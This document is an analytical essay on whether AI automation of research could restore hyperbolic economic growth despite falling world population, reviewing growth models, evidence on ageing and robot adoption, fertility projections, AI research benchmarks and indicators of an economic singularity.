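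If AI merely continues the past pattern of automation, then, it does not prevent the Empty Planet outcome when population shrinks, although it makes the slowdown very gradual. Eventual automation of every task may not help either, because firms automate the last tasks only once machines have improved enough, which may never happen if a shrinking population halts research first. In the fast version, by contrast, a population decline of 1% a year delays the singularity by 24 years compared with the growing population that Jones and Tonetti assume, but does not prevent it, because growth starts at more than twice the required rate of about 1.9% a year.

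The loops in Davidson and colleagues' model can also withstand a falling population, as long as automation is somewhat above their threshold. Suppose that AI does 20% of the work in every sector and the population shrinks by 1% a year. Under the survival condition for all the loops together, growth still accelerates to a singularity if software is improving by more than 1.6% a year, chips by more than 8% and other technology by more than about 0.5%. All three have been improving faster than that. At 14% automation, just above the threshold for a constant population, the required rates are far higher, and other technology is improving much too slowly to meet its rate.

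Population hardly matters in the six-year simulation, because a decline of 1% a year would shrink the workforce by only about 6% before the singularity.

### Elasticity against speed

The two teams' models have more in common than their headline results suggest. Both are semi-endogenous growth models with similar economy-wide returns to research, and in both, growth explodes if machines take over enough work. They differ mainly in how quickly machines can move on to new tasks and in the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is 1 for Davidson and colleagues and 0.3 or less for Jones and Tonetti.

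Jones and Tonetti object to the low thresholds, arguing that explosive growth would slow itself down. As AI labour becomes abundant, the tasks it does become cheap and account for a smaller share of output, so each further doubling of AI labour adds less than the one before. Davidson and colleagues call this endogenous dampening. They accept that it is an important part of the economics of AI, but answer that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to offset it.

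The task model of Aghion and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how fast automation must proceed for AI to keep a constant share of income. With an elasticity of 0.3, the ratio of automated tasks to human tasks must rise by about 62% each time AI labour per person doubles. If AI starts with 13% of tasks and AI labour grows as fast as the stock of AI chips, doubling every seven months, AI would need to do 64% of tasks after three years and 91% after five. This requires automating an average of about 36% of the remaining human tasks each year, roughly nine times the initial pace in Jones and Tonetti's fast version. Better software would raise the requirement further, because it also increases AI labour.

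A singularity within six years is therefore still possible with weak links, but only if AI takes over almost the whole economy in that time. If the elasticity is low, 13% automation is not enough, although growth might begin to accelerate at that point.

The evidence on the elasticity favours Jones and Tonetti. Most estimates for capital and labour are below one, and the elasticity between tasks should be even lower, since firms can respond to expensive labour by automating more tasks as well as by using more of what existing machines produce. The falling share of income spent on computers also suggests an elasticity below one.

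The speed of automation is much harder to judge. Jones and Tonetti find that the automation rate in the private business sector has been close to 2% a year since 1950, and has fallen slightly since 2000. Jones adds that driverless cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the American defence research agency DARPA held its 2005 race for them. He also cites radiologists. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them because AI would soon read scans better. But reading scans was only one of the things radiologists did, and there are now more of them than before, and they earn more.

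Bayesian Investor objects that none of this history includes general-purpose AI. The data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the industry, and until recently each new kind of automation needed its own machine or program. A system that can learn any task might automate the remaining tasks nearly all at once. Bayesian Investor predicts robots that can do ordinary physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. On this view, the elasticity stops mattering once no human task is left as a weak link, and constraints such as energy limit growth instead.

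The logic is sound, and Jones and Tonetti's own model behaves this way once machines can do everything. The forecast about robots is much more speculative because it relies partly on AI's rapid progress in cognitive tasks extending to physical ones. Jones and Tonetti expect some tasks to stay human for decades, including rewiring a renovated building and caring for a confused patient with dementia overnight. Even the fast version of their model is too slow if such tasks are no harder for AI than writing software. But if they are much harder, even a very large number of artificial programmers would raise output only modestly until AI could do those tasks too.

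Jones also points out that weak links may bring the dangers of AI sooner than its benefits. Faster growth requires machines that can do nearly every task, but an attacker needs to break only one link, for instance by using an AI skilled at programming to attack the financial system.

### The time each round takes

Both simulations use equations in which feedback acts instantly, so they omit what Ord calls the generation time, the length of one round of feedback. Ord argues that this delay can turn hyperbolic growth into double-exponential growth.

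A singularity is possible only if the time each round of improvement takes shrinks towards zero fast enough. Suppose the first round takes two years, the second half as long as the first, the third a third as long as the first, and so on. The first hundred rounds take about ten years and the first million about 29, and the total grows without limit, so there is no singularity, however large the improvement in each round. If the rounds shorten fast enough, for example by half each time, even a small fixed improvement per round produces a singularity.

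So the usual condition, that each round of feedback must be larger than the last, is not enough. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the rounds can become arbitrarily short. Software that surrounds an AI model and helps it use tools may take only seconds to modify, but a better way of training models takes months to develop, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. AI may shorten all of these times, but each probably has a minimum.

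The objection applies to the singularities in both papers. It is a particular problem for Davidson and colleagues' 13% threshold, because two thirds of the left side of their condition comes from chip research, where the rounds are among the longest. Their six-year simulation depends less on chips. Without the chip term, the left side falls from about 1.3 to 1.08, still just above one. But the remaining margin comes from higher output paying for more chips, and the economy has to build factories and power stations before it can use those chips.

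A minimum generation time still allows extremely fast growth. If AI doubled its own efficiency every three months and could never do it faster, efficiency would grow 16-fold a year. Ord expects progress in AI to accelerate while machines replace people in the loop and rounds get shorter, then to settle into a much faster exponential, and finally to level off as it approaches some limit. A hyperbola could describe the middle of this path quite well. A minimum generation time is therefore a strong objection to a literal singularity but a much weaker one to a period of explosive growth. The practical question is how short the rounds can become.

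Ord also thinks these models could understate what AI might do. Davidson and colleagues let AI become more efficient, which gives the economy more artificial workers of the same quality. AI could also make itself more intelligent, and would presumably do so whenever that was more useful. Nobody has yet modelled this properly, partly because there is no agreed scale for measuring intelligence.

Rising growth rates alone would not show that an AI system's abilities were heading towards infinity. If they grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, they would never reach it. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report how long their feedback loops take, especially the training of new models.

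## Evidence from ageing countries

Every simulation of AI-driven growth must assume how fast machines take over work. Ageing countries provide some evidence on this, because the ratio of young to older workers has been falling in many of them. If a shortage of workers makes firms automate faster, population decline should harm output less than models with a fixed pace of automation imply.

### Robots where workers are scarce

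In a 2017 paper, the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo found that the economies of countries that aged faster between 1990 and 2015 did not grow more slowly. They suggested that a shortage of younger workers could trigger enough automation to cancel or even reverse the effect of losing labour.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, then looked for this automation in data on industrial robots in 60 countries from 1993 to 2014. They measured ageing as the change from 1990 to 2025 in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to those aged 21 to 55, using forecasts for the later years. A 10-percentage-point rise in this ratio is associated with about 1.6 more robots per thousand industrial workers, compared with an average increase of 3 over the period. Ageing alone accounts for about 35% of the variation between countries in robot adoption. Germany's faster ageing explains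 about half of the gap in adoption between it and the United States.

Causation could also run the other way, since workers migrate to countries with good jobs and robots affect which jobs exist. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore repeat the calculation using only the ageing predicted by birth rates between 1950 and 1984, because robots are very unlikely to have influenced parents' decisions in those years. The estimate rises slightly, and the effect remains when they control for schooling and labour market institutions. The effect is five times as large in the chemicals and plastics industry, which relies heavily on younger and middle-aged workers, as in textiles. Ageing has no similar effect on imports of computers, farm machinery or vending machines, so older societies are not buying more machines of every kind.

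*Automation and population growth* (Abeliansky and Prettner, 2023) studies how fast the population grows instead of how old it is. In data on 60 countries from 1993 to 2013, a 1% increase in population growth goes with a fall of about 2% in the growth rate of robot density, the number of robots per worker. The result holds with standard controls and matches a prediction that *Automation and demographic change*, an earlier version of the paper, derives from a simple model of capital accumulation. But population growth includes migration, so it is weaker evidence of cause than birth rates from decades earlier. Acemoglu and Restrepo also find that population growth has no further relationship with robot adoption once they account for ageing.

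### How a shortage of workers can raise output

Industrial robots mostly do manual work, which younger and middle-aged people do more often than older people. When younger and middle-aged workers become scarcer, their wages rise, and robots that used to cost more than workers become worth buying. Inventors then have more reason to develop better robots. In support of several of these steps, Acemoglu and Restrepo find that ageing raises wages in manufacturing relative to other industries, that ageing countries patent and export more robots, and that robots in the United States mainly reduce the employment and pay of workers aged 35 to 54.

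This explains why output per worker might rise, but not how an economy could lose workers without losing total output. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, derive the condition for this. In their model, a 1% fall in the number of young workers changes total output by

s_L × (x/z − 1)%

where s_L is young workers' share of income. Automating 1% more lowers the value of an extra young worker by x% and the value of further automation by z%. If x is greater than z, the extra automation adds more output than the missing workers would have produced.

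Total output can rise in this model because inventors capture only part of the benefit of their machines, so they develop too little labour-saving technology. A labour shortage pushes them closer to the best level. If they had already chosen that level, losing workers could only lower output net of the technology's cost.

### Birth rates and fifty years of growth

Acemoglu and colleagues test this idea on 107 countries by comparing each country's birth rate in 1950 with growth in its output per working-age adult from 1970 to 2020. Babies born in 1950 reached working age in 1970, and their parents are unlikely to have foreseen later economic growth. They also compare wages, adjusted for workers' age, sex, race and education, across 722 American commuting zones (local labour markets).

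In the simplest comparison, one fewer birth per 100 people is associated with 23 log points (about 26%) more output per working-age adult in 2020. In 1950 the United States had 1.6 fewer births per 100 people than Mexico, so the implied effects are large. The table gives the gain in log points, which are close to percentages when small, with standard errors in brackets. The last column allows each country or commuting zone its own growth trend, which requires data from at least two periods.

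| Comparison | Basic controls | All controls | Separate trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, one 50-year period | 23 (11) | 4 (12) | |
| Countries, two 25-year periods | 22 (5) | 11 (6) | 9 (8) |
| Commuting zones, one 60-year period | 15 (4) | 7 (2) | |
| Commuting zones, two 30-year periods | 11 (2) | 8 (1) | 9 (2) |

Countries' incomes begin to diverge only when the smaller generation reaches working age, as they would if birth rates were the cause. But when Acemoglu and colleagues add birth rates from 1930 and 1940, incomes diverge earlier, perhaps partly because officials failed to record many births in those years.

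Acemoglu and colleagues find that lower birth rates have no clear effect on total output. Fifty years after the birth rate falls by one point, the working-age population is about 16 log points smaller. Since labour receives about 60% of income, this should reduce output by 9.6 log points. But total factor productivity is about 15 log points higher, which more than offsets the loss. Countries with lower birth rates also export more high-tech goods and have a larger share of their patents in information technology, although the estimate for automation patents is too imprecise to rule out zero. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that all this evidence of automation is indirect.

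Better schooling for the smaller generation does not seem to be the explanation. Lower birth rates are associated with slightly less schooling across countries. In the commuting zones, they are associated with more college graduates, but the additional graduates account for only about 1.5 of the more than 10 log points of extra wages.

Acemoglu and colleagues use deaths in the Second World War to separate the effect of an older population from that of a smaller one. Most of the soldiers who died were young men, while civilian deaths affected all ages. Across 31 countries, military deaths equal to 1% of the population were associated with about 9.5% higher income per person in 1985. The same share of civilian deaths was associated with about 3.5% lower income, though this estimate is not statistically different from zero. With so few countries, the results could easily reflect something else,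 such as unusually rapid reconstruction in countries that lost many soldiers.

### Noah Smith's objections

The economics blogger Noah Smith finds the mechanism plausible but still worries about population decline. He points out that the country estimates shrink as Acemoglu and colleagues add controls. If measured factors explain so much of the effect, unmeasured ones may explain the rest, such as the quality of institutions, which Acemoglu has long argued is the main cause of development. Allowing each country its own trend should remove the effect of lasting differences in institutions, but the resulting estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero.

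Smith has a different explanation for the American results. Coastal cities such as Boston had low birth rates in 1940, and after 1970 they attracted talented people and high-tech firms from places like Gary, Indiana. Wages in these cities would then have grown faster even if birth rates had no effect. The estimate holds up when Acemoglu and colleagues allow a separate trend for each commuting zone, but it falls to 2 log points, with a standard error of 1.7, when they also let growth in each period depend on the zone's initial mix of industries. This is a demanding test, but the result doesn't rule out Smith's explanation.

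He also objects to treating a failure to find an effect on total output as evidence that there is none. Stone Center's *Why falling birth rates haven't slowed economic growth* (2026), which summarises the paper, describes total output as unaffected. The estimate for countries is close to zero, but its 95% range runs from about 22% lower output to 30% higher output for each one-point fall in the birth rate.

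Output per working-age adult is also an incomplete measure of living standards, because workers have to support children and retired people. In *How Much Would Continued Low Fertility Affect the US Standard of Living?*, Weil (2026) accounts for this support, natural resources and the pace of technological progress, and concludes that low fertility is likely to reduce consumption per person.

Smith cites several studies that find ageing slows growth, and Acemoglu and colleagues examine two of them. In Maestas, Mullen and Powell's study of American states, the effect disappears without controls for each state's industries. In Hayashi's study of countries, it disappears when growth is compared with the change in the age ratio instead of its level. Because results on both sides depend so much on the choice of controls, there is much stronger evidence that ageing has not clearly reduced output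 per worker than that ageing has raised it.

### Importing ideas

Even if low birth rates did raise output per worker in the countries that had them, they could still slow growth worldwide. A country that produces fewer ideas can still use ideas from abroad, so it loses little unless research shrinks in other countries too. If a country with 1% of the world's researchers loses half its population, then with λ = 1 and β = 3, technology everywhere ends up about 0.17% lower than it would have been. If every country loses half its population, technology ends up 21% lower.

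Comparisons between countries cannot detect this loss. Acemoglu and colleagues' equation includes a term for whatever affects all countries equally in a given period, and that term would absorb a worldwide slowdown in the flow of ideas. They describe their results as inconsistent with models in which larger populations drive growth. That conclusion is fair for models in which each country relies on its own ideas, but not for Jones's Empty Planet result, which concerns the number of people finding ideas worldwide.

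For the same reason, the paper does not contradict Kremer's finding that larger landmasses developed faster, which Smith lists as conflicting evidence. Rising seas had stopped ideas travelling between Kremer's regions, whereas modern countries can buy each other's machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that Germany and Japan made over 80% of the roughly 381,000 robots that firms installed worldwide in 2017. Comparisons between countries therefore also leave out one benefit of ageing, because robots that ageing countries develop for themselves raise output in other countries too.

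### Higher incomes without accelerating growth

Suppose the 2026 estimates are right and total output holds up. In the task model of Aghion and colleagues, with an elasticity of one half and plentiful machines, firms could make up for a workforce that is 16 log points smaller after 30 years by automating about 0.27% more of the remaining human tasks each year. This modest increase in automation would only keep total output where it would have been with more workers.

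The gain in output per working-age adult also appears to slow down. Acemoglu and colleagues follow countries over time and find that a one-point lower birth rate goes with a gain of 22 log points after the smaller generation has been of working age for 20 years, and a further 7 over the next 20. The estimates are imprecise, but they look more like a rise to a higher level of income than accelerating growth. The model behind the estimates is static, so it explains the level of output and not its growth rate.

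The incentive to automate may also stop growing. If it comes from having few young workers relative to older ones, it depends on the age structure, which eventually stabilises when a population shrinks at a constant rate. If nobody died before 70, a population shrinking by 1% a year would end up with 28% more people aged 45 to 70 than aged 20 to 45, and this ratio would then stay the same however few people were left. Abeliansky and Prettner's estimate is more hopeful, because it links slower population growth to faster growth in robot density. Taken literally, it implies that a permanent decline would permanently speed up automation, but 20 years of data from the early spread of robots cannot establish this.

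Future population decline may also be much faster than anything in the data. Smith quotes the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, who compares fertility rates of 1.56 and 0.75 children per woman. At 1.56, the population shrinks by about 0.9% a year and 40% is left after a century. At 0.75, it shrinks by 3.35% a year and 3.5% is left. With λ = 1 and ε = 0.5, technology would have to be improving by 6.7% a year at the lower fertility rate, compared with 1.8% at the higher one, for automated research to lead to a singularity. Acemoglu and colleagues warn that coming demographic changes, particularly in China, are outside the range of their evidence, and that technology may respond differently in future.

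Past wage gains are also an uncertain guide to how AI will affect wages. Smith sees a contradiction between the 2026 paper, in which automation goes with higher wages, and Acemoglu's earlier finding that robots lowered wages in American labour markets. Acemoglu and Restrepo's model can reconcile the two. In the model, wages end up no lower than before the shortage when firms adopt robots because local workers have become scarce, but they can fall when firms adopt robots because technology has improved elsewhere in the world. AI that becomes cheap everywhere at once would be closer to the second case.

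The most important question for hyperbolic growth is whether machines can also do research, and this is where the evidence from ageing countries is thinnest. The robots in these studies replaced people in production. Both the 2021 and 2026 papers measure innovation by the share of patents in a particular field, so they can show that a labour shortage redirects inventors towards certain machines, but not that it produces more inventions overall. Their results on computing also differ. The 2021 paper finds that ageing has no positive effect on the share of patents in computers or software, while the 2026 paper finds that lower birth rates raise the share in information technology, a broad category that includes control equipment and musical instruments. A shortage of researchers would presumably make firms keener to automate research too, but whether they could do so would depend on what AI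 can do.

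## Current data on automation, growth and births

Population decline and automation follow separate timetables, and whether hyperbolic growth returns depends partly on which comes first. Demographers can predict population to some extent decades ahead, because everyone who will be over 30 in 2057 is already alive. Forecasts of AI are far less reliable, and in recent years most have underestimated the pace of progress.

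### When population will peak

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projects that world population will grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. Women have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990. The UN puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. It attributes 79% of the increase up to 2054 to population momentum, the growth that occurs because today's large generations of young people have yet to have children.

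Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect world population to peak much earlier and lower, at about 9 billion around 2056 (reported in Aris, 2026, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*). The usual replacement rate of 2.1 children per woman applies to rich countries, where few children die. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick put the global rate nearer 2.2, and think world fertility has already fallen to about that level. In the UN's central projection, this does not happen for another two decades.

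The two estimates of current fertility are only about 0.1 apart, so most of the 30-year gap between the peaks comes from assumptions about the future. One difference, as the think tank AEI points out, is that the UN expects birth rates to recover somewhat in countries whose populations have already peaked. Most past recoveries have not lasted. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) looks at 55 countries and territories where fertility had fallen below 1.5 by 2006. Fertility later rose by at least 0.2 in 40 of them, but it has since dropped below 1.5 again in 32 of those 40. Much of the rise happened because women stopped postponing births to ever later ages, which can raise the birth rate for a while even if women have no more children over their lifetimes.

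Recent birth data also support the lower projection. In 37 countries with new data, parents had 9.3% fewer babies than the UN had projected. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), 219 of 236 countries also have their own downward trend, and none of these trends is levelling off. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that none of the usual explanations, such as housing costs or women's education, fits this pattern. That makes it hard to say where the decline will stop, but a population peak well before the 2080s now looks more likely than not.

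In growth models, how fast population declines after its peak matters more than when it peaks. The UN projects that population will shrink by less than 0.1% a year between the peak and 2100. IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) describes projections by the demographer Samir KC that continue to 2300. In the central scenario, fertility everywhere converges to 1.75 children per woman. Population falls by 2.4% between about 2080 and 2100, or 0.12% a year, and by another 58% over the following two centuries, or 0.43% a year, to 4.2 billion. The second rate is close to the 0.5% that Jones uses in his model of family choices. In the lowest scenarios, about 1 billion people remain in 2300, which implies a decline of roughly 1% a year.

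With λ = 1 and an optimistic ε of 0.5, if the population shrinks by 0.43% a year, technology would have to be improving by about 0.9% a year for automated research to lead to a singularity. American productivity has grown faster than that since 1950.

Population decline may affect research sooner than world totals suggest. The UN counts 63 countries, with 28% of the world's people, where population peaked before 2024. They include China, Japan, South Korea and most of Europe, which together do much of the world's research. India and Africa could make up the shortfall in researchers, but only if far more of their young people get the necessary education.

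### Ten million virtual researchers

The supply of computing power is growing much faster than the population is shrinking. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI chips in January 2026 at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used as the unit of comparison. According to Epoch AI, this stock tripled in 2025.

Trammell and Korinek estimate that AI chips could support 10 million virtual researchers in early 2026, counting each H100 as roughly one brain. An error in this ratio would mainly change when chips could support that many. If matching a brain took 100 times as much computing, the same chips would support only 100,000 researchers, but at current growth rates the stock of chips would increase 100-fold in about five years. The weaker assumption is that AI software is as capable and efficient as the brain.

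If it were, population decline would hardly affect the number of researchers. A 1% decline would remove about 100,000 human researchers in a year. If the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold in 2026, chip makers will add capacity for that many virtual researchers about every two days. Most chips would be used for other work, such as answering customers' questions.

The growth of computing power has slowed, however. According to Epoch AI, new capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The total stock has been tripling every year, but its growth should also fall towards 2.5-fold if new capacity keeps growing at this slower rate.

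### How well AI does research

A virtual researcher also has to be good at research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures one part of this, the ability to choose experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. It sets eight problems in AI research, such as selecting data to train a language model. The AI system under test describes each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, the same one in every run, carries it out so that programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on a single H100 GPU.

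Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, who worked with the same coding agent under the same limits. The researchers compared each AI system with the best human attempt at each problem. The strongest system, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the experts (95% range 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. AI is therefore probably ahead of the experts on these problems, though the margin is uncertain.

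The trend is harder to interpret. Measured by computing time saved, the best systems' advantage has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Measured by the quality of the final result, it has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023. Both can be true without a sudden change in ability if each doubling of computing time adds the same number of points to a score. A score that rises by a steady percentage gains more points each year, so each year's gain is worth more doublings of computing time than the last. The three-month figure is therefore risky to extrapolate, and it also covers less than a year.

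The problems also have quick feedback and a clear measure of success, and the AI does not have to choose them. *IdeaTaste* (2026) tests AI at an earlier stage of research by comparing more than 90,000 AI proposals with the papers that human researchers in the same areas later published in 2026. The AI agents fell well short of the human communities. They often picked problems similar to those the humans picked, and for similar reasons, but much less often arrived at similar concrete plans. This comparison is also biased, because a good idea that no human had would count against the AI.

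The two results suggest that AI can replace experts in running a well-defined research project, at least in AI research, but not yet in deciding which approaches are worth pursuing. In the model of Davidson and colleagues, this would first raise the automated share of software research and would affect research into medicine or materials much less.

### Forecasts of full automation

Trammell and Korinek cite a median forecast of 2033, from the prediction site Metaculus, for AI that can do any intellectual task as well as people. They also suggest estimating the date from how much data AI needs to learn. People learn new skills from perhaps a ten-thousandth of the data that AI systems need, and the amount AI needs has roughly halved each year. Closing the gap would take about 13 more halvings, so they expect AI to learn as efficiently as people within one to two decades.

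Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month trend into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress. The model's median date for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, moves from mid-2030 to late 2028. Its estimated chance that better research judgment alone could produce a singularity in AI progress rises from 51% to 88%. They call this substitution naive, and it uses the faster of their two trends.

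Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting contests.

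Their recent record suggests that these dates may be too late. Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

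But many of these forecasts were about test scores and company revenue. A forecaster who underestimated AI's mathematical ability may still be right about how long it takes to automate a law firm. The earlier forecasts are also not independent evidence for explosive growth, because the Metaculus date is partly based on models of AI speeding up its own development, as Trammell and Korinek note.

| Date | Population | AI |
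|---|---|---|
| 2028 to 2030 | | Superintelligence, in the AI Futures Model |
| 2033 | | AI matches people at intellectual tasks, on Metaculus |
| 2047 to 2050 | | AI beats top professionals at non-physical work, in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey |
| About 2056 | Peak of 9 billion, in Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's projection | |
| About 2080 | Peak in IIASA's central scenario | |
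| Mid-2080s | Peak of 10.3 billion, in the United Nations projection | |

Even the latest of these AI dates comes before the earliest population peak. That makes Hanson's fear that the world will run out of researchers before it can automate research much less likely to come true. But the AI dates are medians, and they leave a substantial chance that AI will arrive much later. They also do not cover physical work, and production will keep depending on population until robots can do that work too.

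### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

If AI causes explosive growth, economic statistics should eventually show it. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed six tests. Machines should become gross substitutes for labour, productivity growth should rise, and capital's share of income should climb towards 100% as machines take over work. Information technology should make up a growing share of capital, capital should grow faster than output, and official statistics should miss a growing part of productivity growth.

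Before ChatGPT was released, Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Productivity growth was slowing, when an approaching singularity should have made it rise, and capital's share of income was far below 100%. He had reached the same conclusion in a 2015 draft, in which only two of seven indicators pointed towards a singularity, according to Futurism.

Trammell and Korinek report that extending the analysis to 2025 does not change the conclusions. Machines and people are still gross complements, and capital's share of income has risen only modestly, for reasons that probably have little to do with AI. They also mention an examination of the supply chains for robots and computers, where growth could take off first if machines began to build machines. It found little sign of this.

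Trammell is also on the team behind the most recent version, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which began in June 2026 and follows 12 indicators for the United States. It keeps three of Nordhaus's tests and drops two because the data are poor. It also drops the ratio of capital to output, which could rise or fall. Once machines do all the work, output equals capital (K) times its productivity (A), so the ratio is 1/A and falls as machines improve.

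For each indicator, the team estimates the normal range of variation and compares recent values with it. A value in the top 5% counts as strong evidence of a takeoff, one in the next 15% as mild evidence, and one in the bottom 20% as evidence against it.

| Reading | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild evidence | Computing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research assets; growth in electricity generation |
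| Neutral | Growth in output, total factor productivity, labour productivity and energy use; real interest rates; capital's share along the supply chain for electronics, and in the sector where it is highest |
| Evidence against | None |

Five of the 12 indicators show mild or strong evidence, compared with the two or three expected by chance if they varied independently around an unchanged level. But both strong readings come from shares that have been rising since well before modern AI. The method counts the continuation of such a trend as evidence because it compares today's values with 2010 levels. Computing equipment has only regained the share it had in the early 2000s, and the boom that took it there did not cause explosive growth. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees no decisive evidence of takeoff.

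The electronics figure is probably the most informative about machines that build machines. It measures the share of each dollar spent on electronics that becomes capital income rather than wages, counting all suppliers. This share would reach 100% if machines could make more machines without human help, but it is flat or falling slightly.

### What AI has added to output

Building data centres has raised American output more than using AI has. Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that data centre construction has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% with the effects of the stock market boom. At 2% growth a year, 0.3% is less than two months of growth. The effect is small relative to the investment because most of the money pays for imports. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

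Productivity should rise first in software, but AI has increased activity there much more than results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

The figures for coding and releases are consistent with both sides of the dispute about weak links. Suppose that releasing software takes coding and other work, such as deciding what to build, and that AI has sped up only the coding. The figures then imply that coding has a weight of about 25% if the elasticity of substitution is one, and about 36% if it is one half. If coding activity rises to ten times its original level, releases rise by 80% in the first case and 48% in the second. In the second case, releases can never rise by more than 56%, however much code AI writes. A few more years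 of data from software firms could therefore be more useful for estimating the elasticity than national statistics are.

### Why there may be little warning

Steady growth today is only weak evidence against a sudden acceleration, because fast growth in a small part of the economy barely affects the total. Suppose that AI systems do work worth 0.1% of output without human help, and that the value of this work grows 2.5-fold a year, as new computing capacity does. Over the next year they add 0.15 percentage points to economic growth, too little to detect. After two and a half years AI accounts for about 1% of output and adds 1.5 points, as an ordinary boom might. After another two and a half years it adds about 15 points, so national statistics would give perhaps two or three years' notice.

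The warning period could be even shorter if the acceleration begins in research. Better AI software raises output only once firms use it, so progress inside a few laboratories could speed up enormously before it affected GDP. Trammell and Korinek therefore argue that the absence of effects in current data does not rule out dramatic change soon.

Rising wages may not rule out full automation within a few years either. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2024) describes simulations in which AI learns to do all human work within 5 to 20 years. Output grows more than tenfold in 20 years, while labour income rises at first and later falls almost to zero.

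Interest rates should respond earlier, because they depend on how rich people expect to be. In the usual equation for saving, raising expected consumption growth from 2% to 10% a year raises the real interest rate by eight percentage points if σ, which measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption, is one, and by 16 if it is two. Ten-year real rates in the United States are somewhat high but within their historical range. Most investors evidently do not expect explosive growth within ten years, or do not expect to share in it. However, rates reflect investors' opinions, and most opinion about AI has recently been too cautious.

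If the three-month trend in *TasteVal* continues, by about mid-2027 AI will be ten times as efficient as the experts at choosing experiments. Korinek cites an estimate that AI algorithms become about 2.5 times as efficient each year. If AI takes over most research at the leading laboratories and algorithms still improve no faster than this, the case for an explosion driven by software alone would be much weaker. Either the tests measure the wrong skills, or something else, such as computing power for experiments, limits progress.

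The electronics supply chain is the main indicator of how far production has been automated. If AI has been able to do nearly all office work for a decade and people still earn the same share of each dollar spent on chips and computers, machines are not close to reproducing themselves. Fast growth would then depend on automated research overcoming diminishing returns, and estimates for the whole economy suggest it would not.

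Slower versions of the theory are much harder to test. Ordinary growth and unchanged research progress in 2035 would refute a forecast of superintelligence by 2030, but not Jones and Tonetti's slow version, in which growth is still only 2.5% in 2075. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick project that world population will have been falling for almost 20 years by then.
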